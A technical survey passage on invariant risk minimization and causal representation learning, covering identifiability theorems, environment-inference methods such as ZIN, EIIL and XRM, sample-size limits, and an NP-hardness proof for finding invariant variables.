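Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, aim for the first level and then select the label's causes from the recovered features. They assume that the causal graph has no loops or hidden common causes, and that every latent feature depends on the label, the environment or both. They also assume that the label's average given its direct causes is the same in every environment. The mixing function must be smooth, invertible and the same across environments, although independent noise may be added to its output.

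Their central assumption concerns the distribution of the latent features Z once the label and environment are known. It must belong to an exponential family:

p(Z | Y, E) = Q(Z) / N(Y, E) · exp[ T(Z) · λ(Y, E) ]

Here T(Z) is a fixed list of functions of the latent features, Q is a fixed function, and N makes the probabilities add up to one. The label and the environment can affect the distribution only through the coefficients λ. For a single Gaussian feature z, the list is z and z², and the coefficients depend on the mean and variance.

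The list must contain at least two functions of each latent feature. It also contains the outputs of a neural network, which allow the features to depend on one another. Earlier methods assumed that the latent features are independent once the label and environment are known. This is usually false for two causes of the same label. For example, if Y = A + B, knowing Y and A reveals B.

If the list has r entries, the theorem requires r + 1 combinations of label and environment. The differences between the first combination's coefficients and those of the other r must be linearly independent. With ten latent features, the list has at least 20 entries, so the theorem requires at least 21 combinations. If there are two possible labels, that means at least 11 environments, or more once the network's outputs are counted. A numerical label takes many values, so it could in principle supply enough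 variation within one environment.

This requirement excludes some of the cases where one would most want a guarantee. If the label has two values and a feature's distribution given the label is the same in every environment, the feature's two coefficients take only two pairs of values. Their differences then all lie on one line and cannot be linearly independent. The invariant features in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues are examples, as is a cow's shape when only the background changes. For a two-valued label, the theorem therefore requires even the causal features' distributions given the label to change between environments.

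Lu and colleagues estimate the latent features by training a variational autoencoder. One network infers the features from the input, label and environment, and a second reconstructs the input from the inferred features. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and successful optimisation, the method recovers the latent features up to permutation and simple componentwise transformations.

The next step is to test pairs of recovered features to find the causes. Two features count as causes if their dependence on each other increases once the label is known, as with A and B above. The test needs at least two causes. An indirect cause can also pass it, because if C causes A, then C and B become related once Y is known. With unlimited data, including C does no harm, because it adds no information about Y once A and B are known.

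The last step is ordinary training on the selected features. The first network takes the label as input, so the method cannot use it in a new environment, where the label is unknown. Instead, the method searches for the latent features from which the second network best reconstructs the input.

Lu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data, the resulting predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk. They assume that the exponential family has positive density everywhere, which ensures support overlap for the causes. In a finite sample, however, some values with positive density may never occur.

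Their first experiment shows how much this can matter. The label equals its only cause, a latent feature with variance 1. A second latent feature equals the label plus noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 at test. A random neural network turns both features into a ten-dimensional input.

| Mean squared error | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 220.8 |
| IRM | 0.08 | 149.6 |
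| The new method | 0.29 | 28.2 |
| The new method with an ordinary autoencoder | 0.26 | 1,175.0 |
| Always predicting 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new method has a far lower test error than ERM and IRM, and the comparison with an ordinary autoencoder suggests that the improvement comes from identifying the features. But always predicting 0 would give an error of only 1, the variance of the label. The test inputs lie far outside the range of the training sample, where the learned networks are unreliable.

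### Two auxiliary environments

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, need only three environments, one base and two auxiliary, however many variables there are. Each variable is an unknown nonlinear function of its direct causes and its own noise term. These functions are the same in every environment, but the noise distributions change.

The method first looks for a sink, a variable that causes none of the others. At each data point, it measures how the log-density changes as one variable changes, and takes the difference between the base environment and each of two auxiliary ones. For a sink, each difference is the product of two factors, one that depends on the causal mechanism and one that depends only on the sink's noise. The mechanism is the same in both auxiliary environments, so dividing one difference by the other cancels the first factor.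 The ratio then depends only on the sink's noise and is independent of all the other variables. The method removes the variable that passes this independence test and repeats the search until it has ordered them all.

Every noise term must shift, and the two auxiliary environments must differ from the base in sufficiently different ways. For example, changing only the means in a linear model with Gaussian noise is not enough, because all the ratios are then constant and every variable looks like a sink. The theorem also assumes that the causal graph has no loops or hidden common causes, that the noise terms determine the variables through a smooth invertible function, and that the variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

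Under these assumptions, the three environments identify the whole causal graph. They also identify the mechanisms, up to an invertible transformation of each noise term. Other results on nonlinear mixtures need more environments as the number of variables grows. The number stays at three here because a graph without loops restricts the mixture. The first variable in the causal order depends on one noise term, the second on at most two, and so on.

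However, the theorem requires the causal variables to be observed and recovers only hidden noise terms, so it does not solve the problem of the cow photograph. A label with two values also cannot be one of the causal variables, because a smooth invertible function cannot produce it.

Montagna and Locatello conclude that two auxiliary environments are enough for reliable prediction under interventions. For a numerical label, this holds if the distribution of the label's noise in the new environment is known, for example because it is the same as in the base environment. But the theorem also requires this distribution to change between the training environments. Suppose the label is a cause plus noise, and the noise has means of 0, 1 and 3 in the three training environments. The method can identify the cause and its effect, but its predictions in a fourth environment may be off by an unknown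 constant.

In simulations with 3,000 observations per environment, the estimated causal order contradicted about 10% of the arrows in graphs with 3 variables and about 30% in graphs with 20. Four standard methods that use a single environment did no better than a random order. The algorithm is meant mainly as a check on the theory.

### Choosing among three invariance conditions

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) learn a representation without trying to recover individual latent features. They start from the three families of graphs that Wang and Veitch distinguished, each with its own invariance condition, and use the data to select a family. Their objective is the highest loss in any training environment plus a penalty based on how far the representation violates each condition. The penalty gradually concentrates on the condition with the smallest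 violation.

The selection rests on the idea that an accurate representation can satisfy the right condition but not the wrong ones. The theorem assumes that the true graph belongs to one of the three families and that the data show no independence beyond what the graph implies. The distribution of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs must all vary between environments. With n examples per environment, the probability of choosing the right family is then at least

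1 − 6·exp(−nη² / (2048κ⁴))

where η is the smallest violation of a wrong condition by any sufficiently accurate representation, and κ² is an upper limit on the kernel, the similarity function used to measure dependence. With η = 0.1 and κ = 1, a guarantee of 95% takes about 980,000 examples per environment. The method needed far fewer in simulations, where it chose correctly in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples in total.

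The theorem measures accuracy on the training environments, which is a problem when the invariant features are only partially informative. In the original Colored MNIST, the highest error across the training environments is 20% for a classifier that follows colour and 25% for one that follows shape. Ignoring colour therefore increases training error. If the theorem's definition of "accurate" is strict enough to exclude the shape classifier, there may be no accurate representation that satisfies the right condition.

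Choosing the right family does not guarantee good predictions in an unseen environment. The bound on the test risk is the sum of the highest training risk, an estimation error and a term proportional to the distance between the new environment's causal mechanisms and those of the nearest training environment. Behnam and Wang also state that, with unlimited data, the risk approaches the lowest possible for a representation that satisfies the true condition. The bound alone does not imply this, because more data do not shrink the distance term.

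Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction shows why such a term matters. Inside the balls, that representation keeps only features whose distribution given the label is fixed, so it comes very close to satisfying the right condition for its graph, in which the label causes the features. The method could select the correct family and still return a predictor that fails far from the training data.

On a version of Colored MNIST, the method chose the intended family in 92% of runs. Its test accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, although the penalty weight was chosen using test accuracy. All three scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

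| Approach | Main requirements | What the data identify | Does prediction in an unseen environment follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover latent features, then select causes | Exponential family; enough variation in every latent feature | Each latent feature, up to order and a componentwise transformation | Yes, with unlimited data and if the label's average given its causes is fixed |
| Recover the graph of observed variables | Two auxiliary environments; every noise term shifts; no hidden common causes | The graph, and the mechanisms up to a transformation of each noise term | Only if the label's noise in the new environment is known |
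| Select an invariance condition | One of three graph families; three kinds of variation | The family of graphs | Only approximately, and only near the training environments |

### When the invariant block is enough

Predicting the label often requires much less than recovering every latent feature. Suppose the learner has recovered the invariant features Z₁ only as a block, ĉ = h(Z₁), where h is an unknown invertible function. Since h loses no information, the best prediction from ĉ is the same as from Z₁. For example, suppose an animal is a camel whenever its legs are longer than a metre, and ĉ consists of the sum and difference of leg and neck length. The classifier can add the two to get twice the leg length, then compare that with two metres.

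The block is enough for a classifier with low worst-case risk if the label has the same relation to the whole block in the unseen environments, the classifier is flexible enough to compensate for h, and the block's values stay within the training range. A nonlinear h can turn a straight decision boundary into a curved one, which a linear classifier cannot reproduce. Outside the training range, h is unknown, so even a linear relation between Z₁ and the label no longer helps.

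In the setting of Toyota and Fukumizu, an invariant representation uses only the invariant block but need not keep all of it. If the label depends only on the sum of two invariant features, a representation that keeps just the sum predicts the label as well as one that keeps both features.

Recovering a block of latent features is not enough if an unseen environment changes only some of them. In an earlier example, a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ both had a stable relation to the label in training, but a new environment set X₂ to one million. A learner that had recovered only the block might have X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂ as its features. If it dropped either one, the other would still depend on X₂. The learner would need to recover X₁ and X₂ separately and know which one is the cause.

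Whether the features can be separated depends on how they vary. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from those changes can recover the two only as a single block. That block is enough to predict a label that depends on both in a stable way, but not to predict what happens when only sentiment changes.

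## When the data do not say which environment they came from

Most of the guarantees so far rely on comparing training environments, so the learner must know which environment each example came from. Many datasets do not record this, because the information was hard to collect or would have compromised privacy. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, in general, a learner cannot recover the environments from the pooled inputs and labels without further assumptions.

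### One dataset, two causal explanations

Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which correspond to the shape and colour in Colored MNIST. Two different processes could have produced the data, each with two environments of equal size:

- **Shape is invariant.** The label matches the shape 75% of the time. Colour then copies the label, correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
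- **Colour is invariant.** The label matches the colour 85% of the time. Shape then copies the label, correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Once the environments are pooled, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time under both processes. Errors in shape and colour are also independent of each other under both, so the probabilities multiply:

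| | Calculation | Share of pooled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 0.75 × 0.85 | 63.75% |
| Only shape matches | 0.75 × 0.15 | 11.25% |
| Only colour matches | 0.25 × 0.85 | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 0.25 × 0.15 | 3.75% |

The two labels are equally common in both cases, so the pooled distributions are identical, and no amount of pooled data can show which process is the true one. The difference matters if the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in an unseen environment. If shape is invariant, a classifier that follows shape would then be right 75% of the time and one that follows colour 10%. If colour is invariant, the figures would be 10% and 85%. If the data also recorded which environment each example came from, they would reveal the invariant feature, because only that feature agrees with the label equally often in both environments.

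The general theorem is that for any such pooled distribution, another causal model produces the same distribution but has a spurious feature among its invariant ones. Lin and colleagues construct this model by reversing the order in which the variables arise. The new model draws the spurious feature first, then the label from its pooled distribution given that feature, and finally the originally invariant feature from its distribution given the other two. Any joint distribution can be factored in this order, so the new model reproduces the original distribution exactly, but the spurious feature is now a direct cause of the label. The construction puts no limits on the functions or the noise in the new model, so an assumption that restricted them might rule it out.

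### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

Lin and colleagues turned the second process into a dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the invariant feature and the digit's shape is spurious. They compared methods on both MCOLOR and the original Colored MNIST. One method, learning from failure, trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. Another, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), divides the pooled data into environments and then applies IRM.

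| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. EIIL slightly outperformed IRM on Colored MNIST but used the wrong feature on MCOLOR, so its Colored MNIST result is little evidence that it can find invariant features in general.

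### Treating a model's errors as a sign of the environment

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariant learning method such as IRM.

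On Colored MNIST, the reference model follows colour. The division with the largest penalty puts the examples the model classifies correctly in one environment and its errors in the other. Colour then matches the label 100% of the time in the first environment and never in the second, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. IRM therefore stops using colour and relies on shape. The match between colour and label differs much more between these environments than between the original ones, which may explain why EIIL can do better than IRM with the true environment labels.

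The pooled data in MCOLOR have the same distribution, so the reference model again relies on colour and EIIL splits the data the same way. IRM again relies on shape, which is now the spurious feature.

EIIL thus assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge this and test it by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST, randomly flipping labels to simulate annotators' errors. EIIL matched or outperformed IRM when more than 20% of labels were flipped, but it failed below 10%. At 5% noise, shape matches the label 95% of the time and colour 85%, so a reference model trained by ERM follows shape. Splitting the data by that model's errors then makes shape look unstable, while colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. EIIL worked well at every noise level when Creager and colleagues supplied a reference model that used only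 colour.

In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, the spurious feature predicted the label correctly about 85% of the time in training. EIIL's worst test accuracy was 49.2% when the invariant feature was correct 80% of the time, but only 16.8% when it was correct 90% of the time. EIIL probably did worse in the second case because the reference model relied more on the invariant feature.

Other methods make the reference model rely on the spurious feature in different ways. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) lists small networks, strong regularisation, short training and loss functions that favour easy examples. These choices have to be precise. Although the methods train without environment labels, researchers often make these choices using validation data with known groups, such as waterbirds on land. Much of the methods' success depends on these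 group labels. Without them, EIIL's reported worst-group accuracy falls from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA.

Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, avoids this. It trains two networks on separate halves of the data and gradually replaces each example's label with the confident prediction of the network that has not trained on it. This pushes both networks towards whatever they learn most easily. The examples that either network gets wrong, judged by the original labels, form one environment, and the rest form the other. Using these environments, a standard method that minimises worst-group loss reaches an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on four benchmarks, about the same as with human group labels.

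XRM still assumes that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues show this with four versions of the coloured digits:

| Invariant feature | Pooled agreement with the label | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape 75%, colour 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | Shape 75%, colour 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | Shape 85%, colour 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | Shape 85%, colour 75% | 75% | 40% |

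The top two rows have the same pooled distribution, and so do the bottom two. XRM does better than ERM whenever shape is invariant, even if shape is also the stronger predictor, and worse whenever colour is invariant. The training data cannot show which method to use.

### What auxiliary information must satisfy

Lin and colleagues instead use additional information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Call this information T. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ(T) that assigns examples to environments. It chooses ρ to make the following penalty as large as possible, while the representation and classifier minimise the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty:

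penalty = loss of one shared classifier − loss of separate classifiers for each inferred environment

The guarantee has two main conditions. Let Z₁ be the invariant features, and let H(Y | A) be the lowest possible log loss when predicting the label Y from A.

- **Condition 1, invariance is preserved:** H(Y | Z₁, ρ(T)) = H(Y | Z₁) for every function ρ. No division of the data by T may help predict the label once the invariant features are known.
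- **Condition 2, spurious features are exposed:** for every spurious feature U, some function ρ makes H(Y | U) − H(Y | U, ρ(T)) at least C, where C is a fixed positive number. At least one division must reveal that the feature's relation to the label changes.

Suppose T reveals the two original environments in Colored MNIST. The losses, in bits, are then:

| Features used | Shared classifier | Separate classifiers | Penalty |
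|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.595 | 0.014 |
| Shape and colour | 0.511 | 0.499 | 0.012 |

Both conditions hold, but colour's penalty is small because its reliability changes only from 80% to 90%. Shape alone has the lowest total only if λ is above about 24.

The theorem also assumes that the learner observes the features separately, so it only has to select among them. The classifier must be flexible enough, every feature must add information about the label that the others lack, and adding features must not remove a spurious feature's penalty. Under these assumptions and for a suitable range of λ, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features.

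The last two assumptions exclude fully informative invariant features, because when those features are fully informative, a classifier that uses both shape and background receives no penalty. Lin and colleagues consider such cases rare because labels usually contain noise, but invariant features can be fully informative even when labels are noisy, as shown in the section on label noise.

They prove a similar result for linear mixtures if some way of splitting the data by T produces environments in linear general position. They have no guarantee for nonlinear mixtures.

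### How the two conditions fail

Condition 1 holds if T is independent of the label given the invariant features. It fails if T directly causes the label or is an effect of it, because T then carries further information about the label. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to identify land cover from satellite data on other continents, then tested them on data from Africa. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% when it used location to form environments and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the fact that climate itself helps predict the type of land cover.

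Condition 2 fails if T is unrelated to the changes in the spurious features. In one simulation, each example had two map coordinates, but the spurious feature's reliability changed along only one of them. The invariant feature was right 80% of the time.

| Information used to form environments | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| The relevant coordinate | None | 77.2% |
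| The other coordinate | 2 | 16.8% |
| The input features | 1 | 26.0% |
| The input features and the label | 1 | 58.9% |

The last row illustrates why ZIN cannot use the label to form the environments. If it did, it could put all examples with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in the other. The environment would then determine the label, and even the invariant feature would have a large penalty.

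Lin and colleagues argue that EIIL has the same weakness, because it assigns each example to an environment separately. On the coloured digits, however, EIIL's narrower penalty prevents this particular failure. For the best colour predictor, the IRMv1 gradient is zero within each label group, so dividing the examples by label would give no penalty.

More auxiliary information can help with Condition 2, provided it does not violate Condition 1. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, where smiling was spuriously related to gender. ZIN formed environments from other attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses. With one attribute, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using environments based on gender.

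Lin and colleagues also prove that the conditions are necessary, but only for ZIN. If Condition 1 fails, another selection of features has a lower penalised loss than the correct one. The same is true if some spurious feature never has a penalty, assuming that combining two stable features gives a stable combination. These results do not rule out a method that uses other knowledge, such as which features are easy to learn.

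### Finding the auxiliary information in the inputs

Condition 1 is hard to check because it refers to the invariant features, which the learner is trying to find. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) replace this condition with one that can be tested on the pooled data. They look for features that are independent of the label and use these to form environments.

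The proof relies on two standard assumptions about causal graphs. Under faithfulness, variables are independent only when the graph implies it, so a feature that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. Under the Markov property, given its direct causes, the label is independent of everything that is not its effect. Together, the two assumptions imply that the selected features satisfy Condition 1.

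This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. In the example with two binary features, both are related to the label, so the method has no features from which to form environments. Even when independent features exist, Condition 2 requires them to expose every spurious feature, which the learner cannot check without knowing which features are spurious.

Faithfulness can also fail, as in the earlier variant of the coloured digits where colour depends on whether the label was flipped. If the labels are balanced, colour is independent of the label, so the method could use colour to form environments, even though colour carries information about the flips and so violates Condition 1.

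On the smile task, the better of Tan and colleagues' two versions had a worst test accuracy of 60.3% without any auxiliary attributes, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 67.3% for ZIN with seven attributes. Their other version, which selects existing features instead of learning new ones, reached 45.7%.

### Graph data and the strength of correlations

In a molecule, one group of atoms may cause a property while another only tends to occur alongside it. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using artificial graphs made of an invariant part and a spurious part. Suppose the invariant part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both of two environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. If the environments are pooled in equal amounts, each part disagrees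 with the label 20% of the time, and the invariant part cannot be identified from the pooled data alone.

Some methods try to create new environments by recombining parts of different graphs. Chen and colleagues show that this can make matters worse. If the method mistakes the spurious part for the invariant one, it keeps the spurious part with its label and attaches random versions of the truly invariant part. In the new graphs, the invariant part matches the label only half the time, while the spurious correlation is as strong as before.

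They propose two assumptions:

- **Variation sufficiency:** for every spurious part, at least two training environments differ in how that part relates to the label, while the invariant part's relation stays the same.
- **Variation consistency:** the invariant and spurious parts are never equally strongly related to the label in any training environment. The intended meaning is that the same part is the stronger one throughout.

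Variation consistency alone does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, contrary to what Chen and colleagues state. The counterexample has two processes that both satisfy the assumption and produce the same pooled data. In the first, shape is invariant and matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment, so the spurious feature is always the stronger predictor. In the second, colour is invariant and matches the label 85% of the time, while shape matches it 80% or 70% of the time, so the invariant feature is always the stronger predictor. To tell the two apart, the learner would also need to know whether the stronger predictor is the invariant or the spurious feature.

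GALA gets this additional information from an assistant model trained by ERM. It separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. The theorem assumes that the spurious parts in the two groups are independent given the label. In MCOLOR, an assistant that predicted the label from colour would violate this assumption, because the spurious shape would match the label 75% of the time in both groups.

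GALA did well in experiments whether the invariant or the spurious part was stronger. When the invariant part had a strength of 80% and the spurious part 60%, its accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 77.3% for ERM. When the strengths were 70% and 90%, its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM. These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, because none of the four artificial datasets was the mirror image of another. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) relies on a different assumption, that a form of training without labels tends to learn the spurious part.

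### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work states its assumptions more explicitly but still needs them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. After a period of ordinary training, they measure how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. They put the half with the lowest values in one environment and the rest in the other.

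This half provably contains every example that contradicts the spurious correlation if the network uses the spurious feature, other variation is too small to hide that feature's effect, and the contradicting examples make up at most half the data. Another result bounds the error in the worst true group, but only if each true group's distribution is close to that of an inferred environment. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images contradict the usual pairing of bird and background, so they can make up at most 10% of either half. The bound therefore cannot guarantee a worst-group accuracy above 10%, although the method achieved 93.1%.

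That accuracy also depends on group labels in the validation data, which the method uses to refit the last layer and choose among models. In one comparison, forming environments from the network being trained instead of a fixed reference model raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before refitting. After refitting, the fixed reference model gave 90.6% and the network being trained gave 90.3%.

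Zhou and colleagues give a stricter counterpart of Condition 2 for linear Gaussian models with known environments. It requires differences between environments to expose every combination of spurious features, not only each feature separately. This excludes cases like the stable combination of A and B in the earlier Gaussian example.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests constructed environments by checking whether the inputs predict the environment and account for its association with the label. This test is weaker than Condition 1, which concerns the invariant features alone. If the red digits formed one environment and the green digits the other, the inputs would fully account for the association, but knowing the environment would still improve a prediction of the label from shape.

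*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives guarantees that do not assume an invariant representation exists. Such guarantees can limit a predictor's risk but cannot show that it uses only causal features.

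## What finite data and limited computation allow

Most of the theorems so far assume that the learner knows the exact distribution of each training environment. In practice, the learner has only a sample, and sampling error makes every feature look slightly unstable. The learner also has limited computing time, so it may be unable to search every possible set of features.

### Sampling noise breaks exact invariance

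Kamath and colleagues show how little noise it takes. In the two-bit model, they start with three training environments in which the linear form of IRM selects the right predictor, 0.5X₁, which uses only shape. They then shift the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as a stand-in for sampling error:

| | Shape disagrees with the label | Colour disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 25% → 24.5% | 10% → 10.5% |
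| Second environment | 25% → 25.5% | 20% → 19.5% |
| Third environment | 25% → 25.1% | 30% → 30.2% |

After the shift, the linear form returns 0 for every input. The best weight on shape is now 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no single weight is optimal in all three. Exact IRM has the same problem. If the samples also contain slightly different shares of each label, not even a constant predictor is optimal in all three.

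Errors of this size are normal. With 7,500 examples per environment, an estimate of a 25% error rate has a standard error of half a percentage point. More data make the differences smaller but do not remove them.

IRMv1 can tolerate such differences because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. In the shifted environments, the penalty on the shape predictor is about 0.00005 before multiplying by λ, so this predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the constant 0 until λ exceeds about 7,300. It has a lower objective than the predictor from ordinary training only when λ is above about 40. Kamath and colleagues suggest raising λ gradually as the sample grows, so that the penalty becomes strict only as the noise shrinks. They also point to a version, analysed by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, that accepts any predictor whose gradients are close enough to zero.

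### When the environments differ enough

Whether noise of a given size matters depends on how much the environments really differ. Zhou and colleagues study this in a linear-Gaussian model. The input has d dimensions, of which k are invariant and the other d − k are spurious. The two parts, X_inv and X_sp, lie in perpendicular subspaces that the learner does not know. In the version with the most explicit results,

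Y = w·X_inv + noise

X_sp = μₑY + noise with variance 1

The vector w has length 1, and only the vector μₑ changes between environments. The learner's task is to find the invariant subspace.

The learner tests a candidate subspace V by predicting the label from the part of the input that lies in V. The invariance gap of V measures how much the distribution of the label given this part differs between environments. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, for the pair of environments that differ most. The invariant subspace has a gap of zero, and it is identifiable if no other k-dimensional subspace does.

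Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between environments in a matrix:

F = the sum over all pairs of environments of (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

If F has full rank, d − k, the relation between every spurious direction and the label changes somewhere in the training data. The invariant subspace is then identifiable, apart from exceptional cancellations. The differences between m points span at most m − 1 directions, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, as in the Gaussian classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

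With fewer environments, some spurious direction has the same relation to the label in all of them. Replacing one invariant dimension with this direction gives another subspace with a gap of zero. Fewer environments can therefore be enough only under a further assumption, for example that each invariant feature is a single coordinate of the input.

Zhou and colleagues also define a simpler measure of diversity, the separation γ. For each value of X_inv, they find the largest difference between environments in the mean of any spurious feature. γ is the root mean square of these differences over all values of X_inv. In the model above, γ is the largest difference between environments in any single entry of μₑ.

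A large separation does not ensure full rank, because γ looks at one feature at a time. Suppose there are two spurious features:

| Values of μₑ in training | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| The same three and (0, 1) | 3 | 4 |

Both features change a lot across the first three environments, but in all three the first feature minus the second equals Y plus noise. This difference looks as stable as a truly invariant feature. In the fourth environment it equals −Y plus noise, which shows that it is spurious.

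### How many examples it takes

Let n be the number of examples in each of m environments. Zhou and colleagues show that, under their regularity conditions, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

k(d − k) / (n·m)

The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The conditions include a minimum separation and an invariance gap that grows with the square of the distance from the true subspace. Zhou and colleagues assume this growth rather than derive it from the model.

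For the model with μₑ, they also find a threshold for the number of examples per environment:

n* = C · k(d − k) / (m·γ²)

Below half this number, every method has a large worst-case error. Above twice this number, some method has a squared error of order k(d − k)/(n·m·γ²). This result requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to be at least proportional to γ², which excludes cases like the one in the first row of the table above.

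The theorem does not give a value for C, so only ratios are meaningful. With d = 20 and k = 4, there are 16 spurious dimensions and full rank takes 17 environments:

| Environments | γ | Threshold per environment | Threshold in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 3.8C | 64C |
| 17 | 0.5 | 15C | 256C |
| 17 | 0.1 | 376C | 6,400C |
| 34 | 0.1 | 188C | 6,400C |

Halving the separation quadruples the number of examples needed. Doubling the number of environments at the same separation halves the examples needed in each but leaves the total unchanged.

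### Experiments on diversity and sample size

Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and only four environments. That is far fewer than 17, but each invariant feature was a single coordinate, which leaves 4,845 possible sets of four. They scored the method by the share of the invariant features it found.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
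| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing 4 of the 20 features at random would give an average score of 0.20, so at the lowest separation the method did no better than chance.

On a version of the coloured digits, IRM was 10 percentage points less accurate than a network given grey images when both had 500 training examples. The gap fell to 2 points with 2,000 examples. The network given grey images cannot use colour, so the comparison shows how much data IRM needs to discover that colour is spurious.

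The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. The table shows worst-group accuracy in settings that Zhou and colleagues describe as low and high diversity.

| Worst-group accuracy, low → high diversity | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% |

In the low-diversity setting for CelebA and Waterbirds, the environments share a strong spurious correlation, which the high-diversity setting removes. ERM ignores environments, yet it gained more than IRM from this change on both datasets. The improvement may therefore come from the weaker correlation rather than from more informative environments.

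Zhou and colleagues propose a check to run before using an invariant method. For each feature that an ordinarily trained network has learned, it measures how much the feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the median variation is small, they advise collecting more varied environments before collecting more examples. Like γ, this check measures features one at a time, so it would miss the stable combination in the earlier example.

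### Finding invariant variables is NP-hard

Exhaustive search can check 4,845 feature sets quickly, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 features from 100, which is too many to check. In the simulations, the best polynomial-time method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

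*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fast algorithm is unlikely to replace the search in general, even for linear models with directly observed variables. It considers a learner that has the exact covariances in two environments, so there is no sampling error, and must decide only whether some set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

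The proof translates a logic problem, 3SAT, into a question about invariance. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The translation works as follows:

1. Each clause has seven combinations of truth values that satisfy it. Create one input variable for each, plus one extra variable for the whole formula.
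2. In the first environment, make the inputs uncorrelated and give each a covariance of 1 with the label. Every regression coefficient is then 1, whichever variables the regression includes.
3. In the second environment, add a covariance of 1 between any two variables that contradict each other, for example because one makes A true and the other makes A false.
4. Set the remaining covariances so that the coefficients are again all 1 only if the set contains the extra variable and exactly one variable per clause, with no contradictions.

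An invariant set therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with nine clauses becomes a problem with 64 variables.

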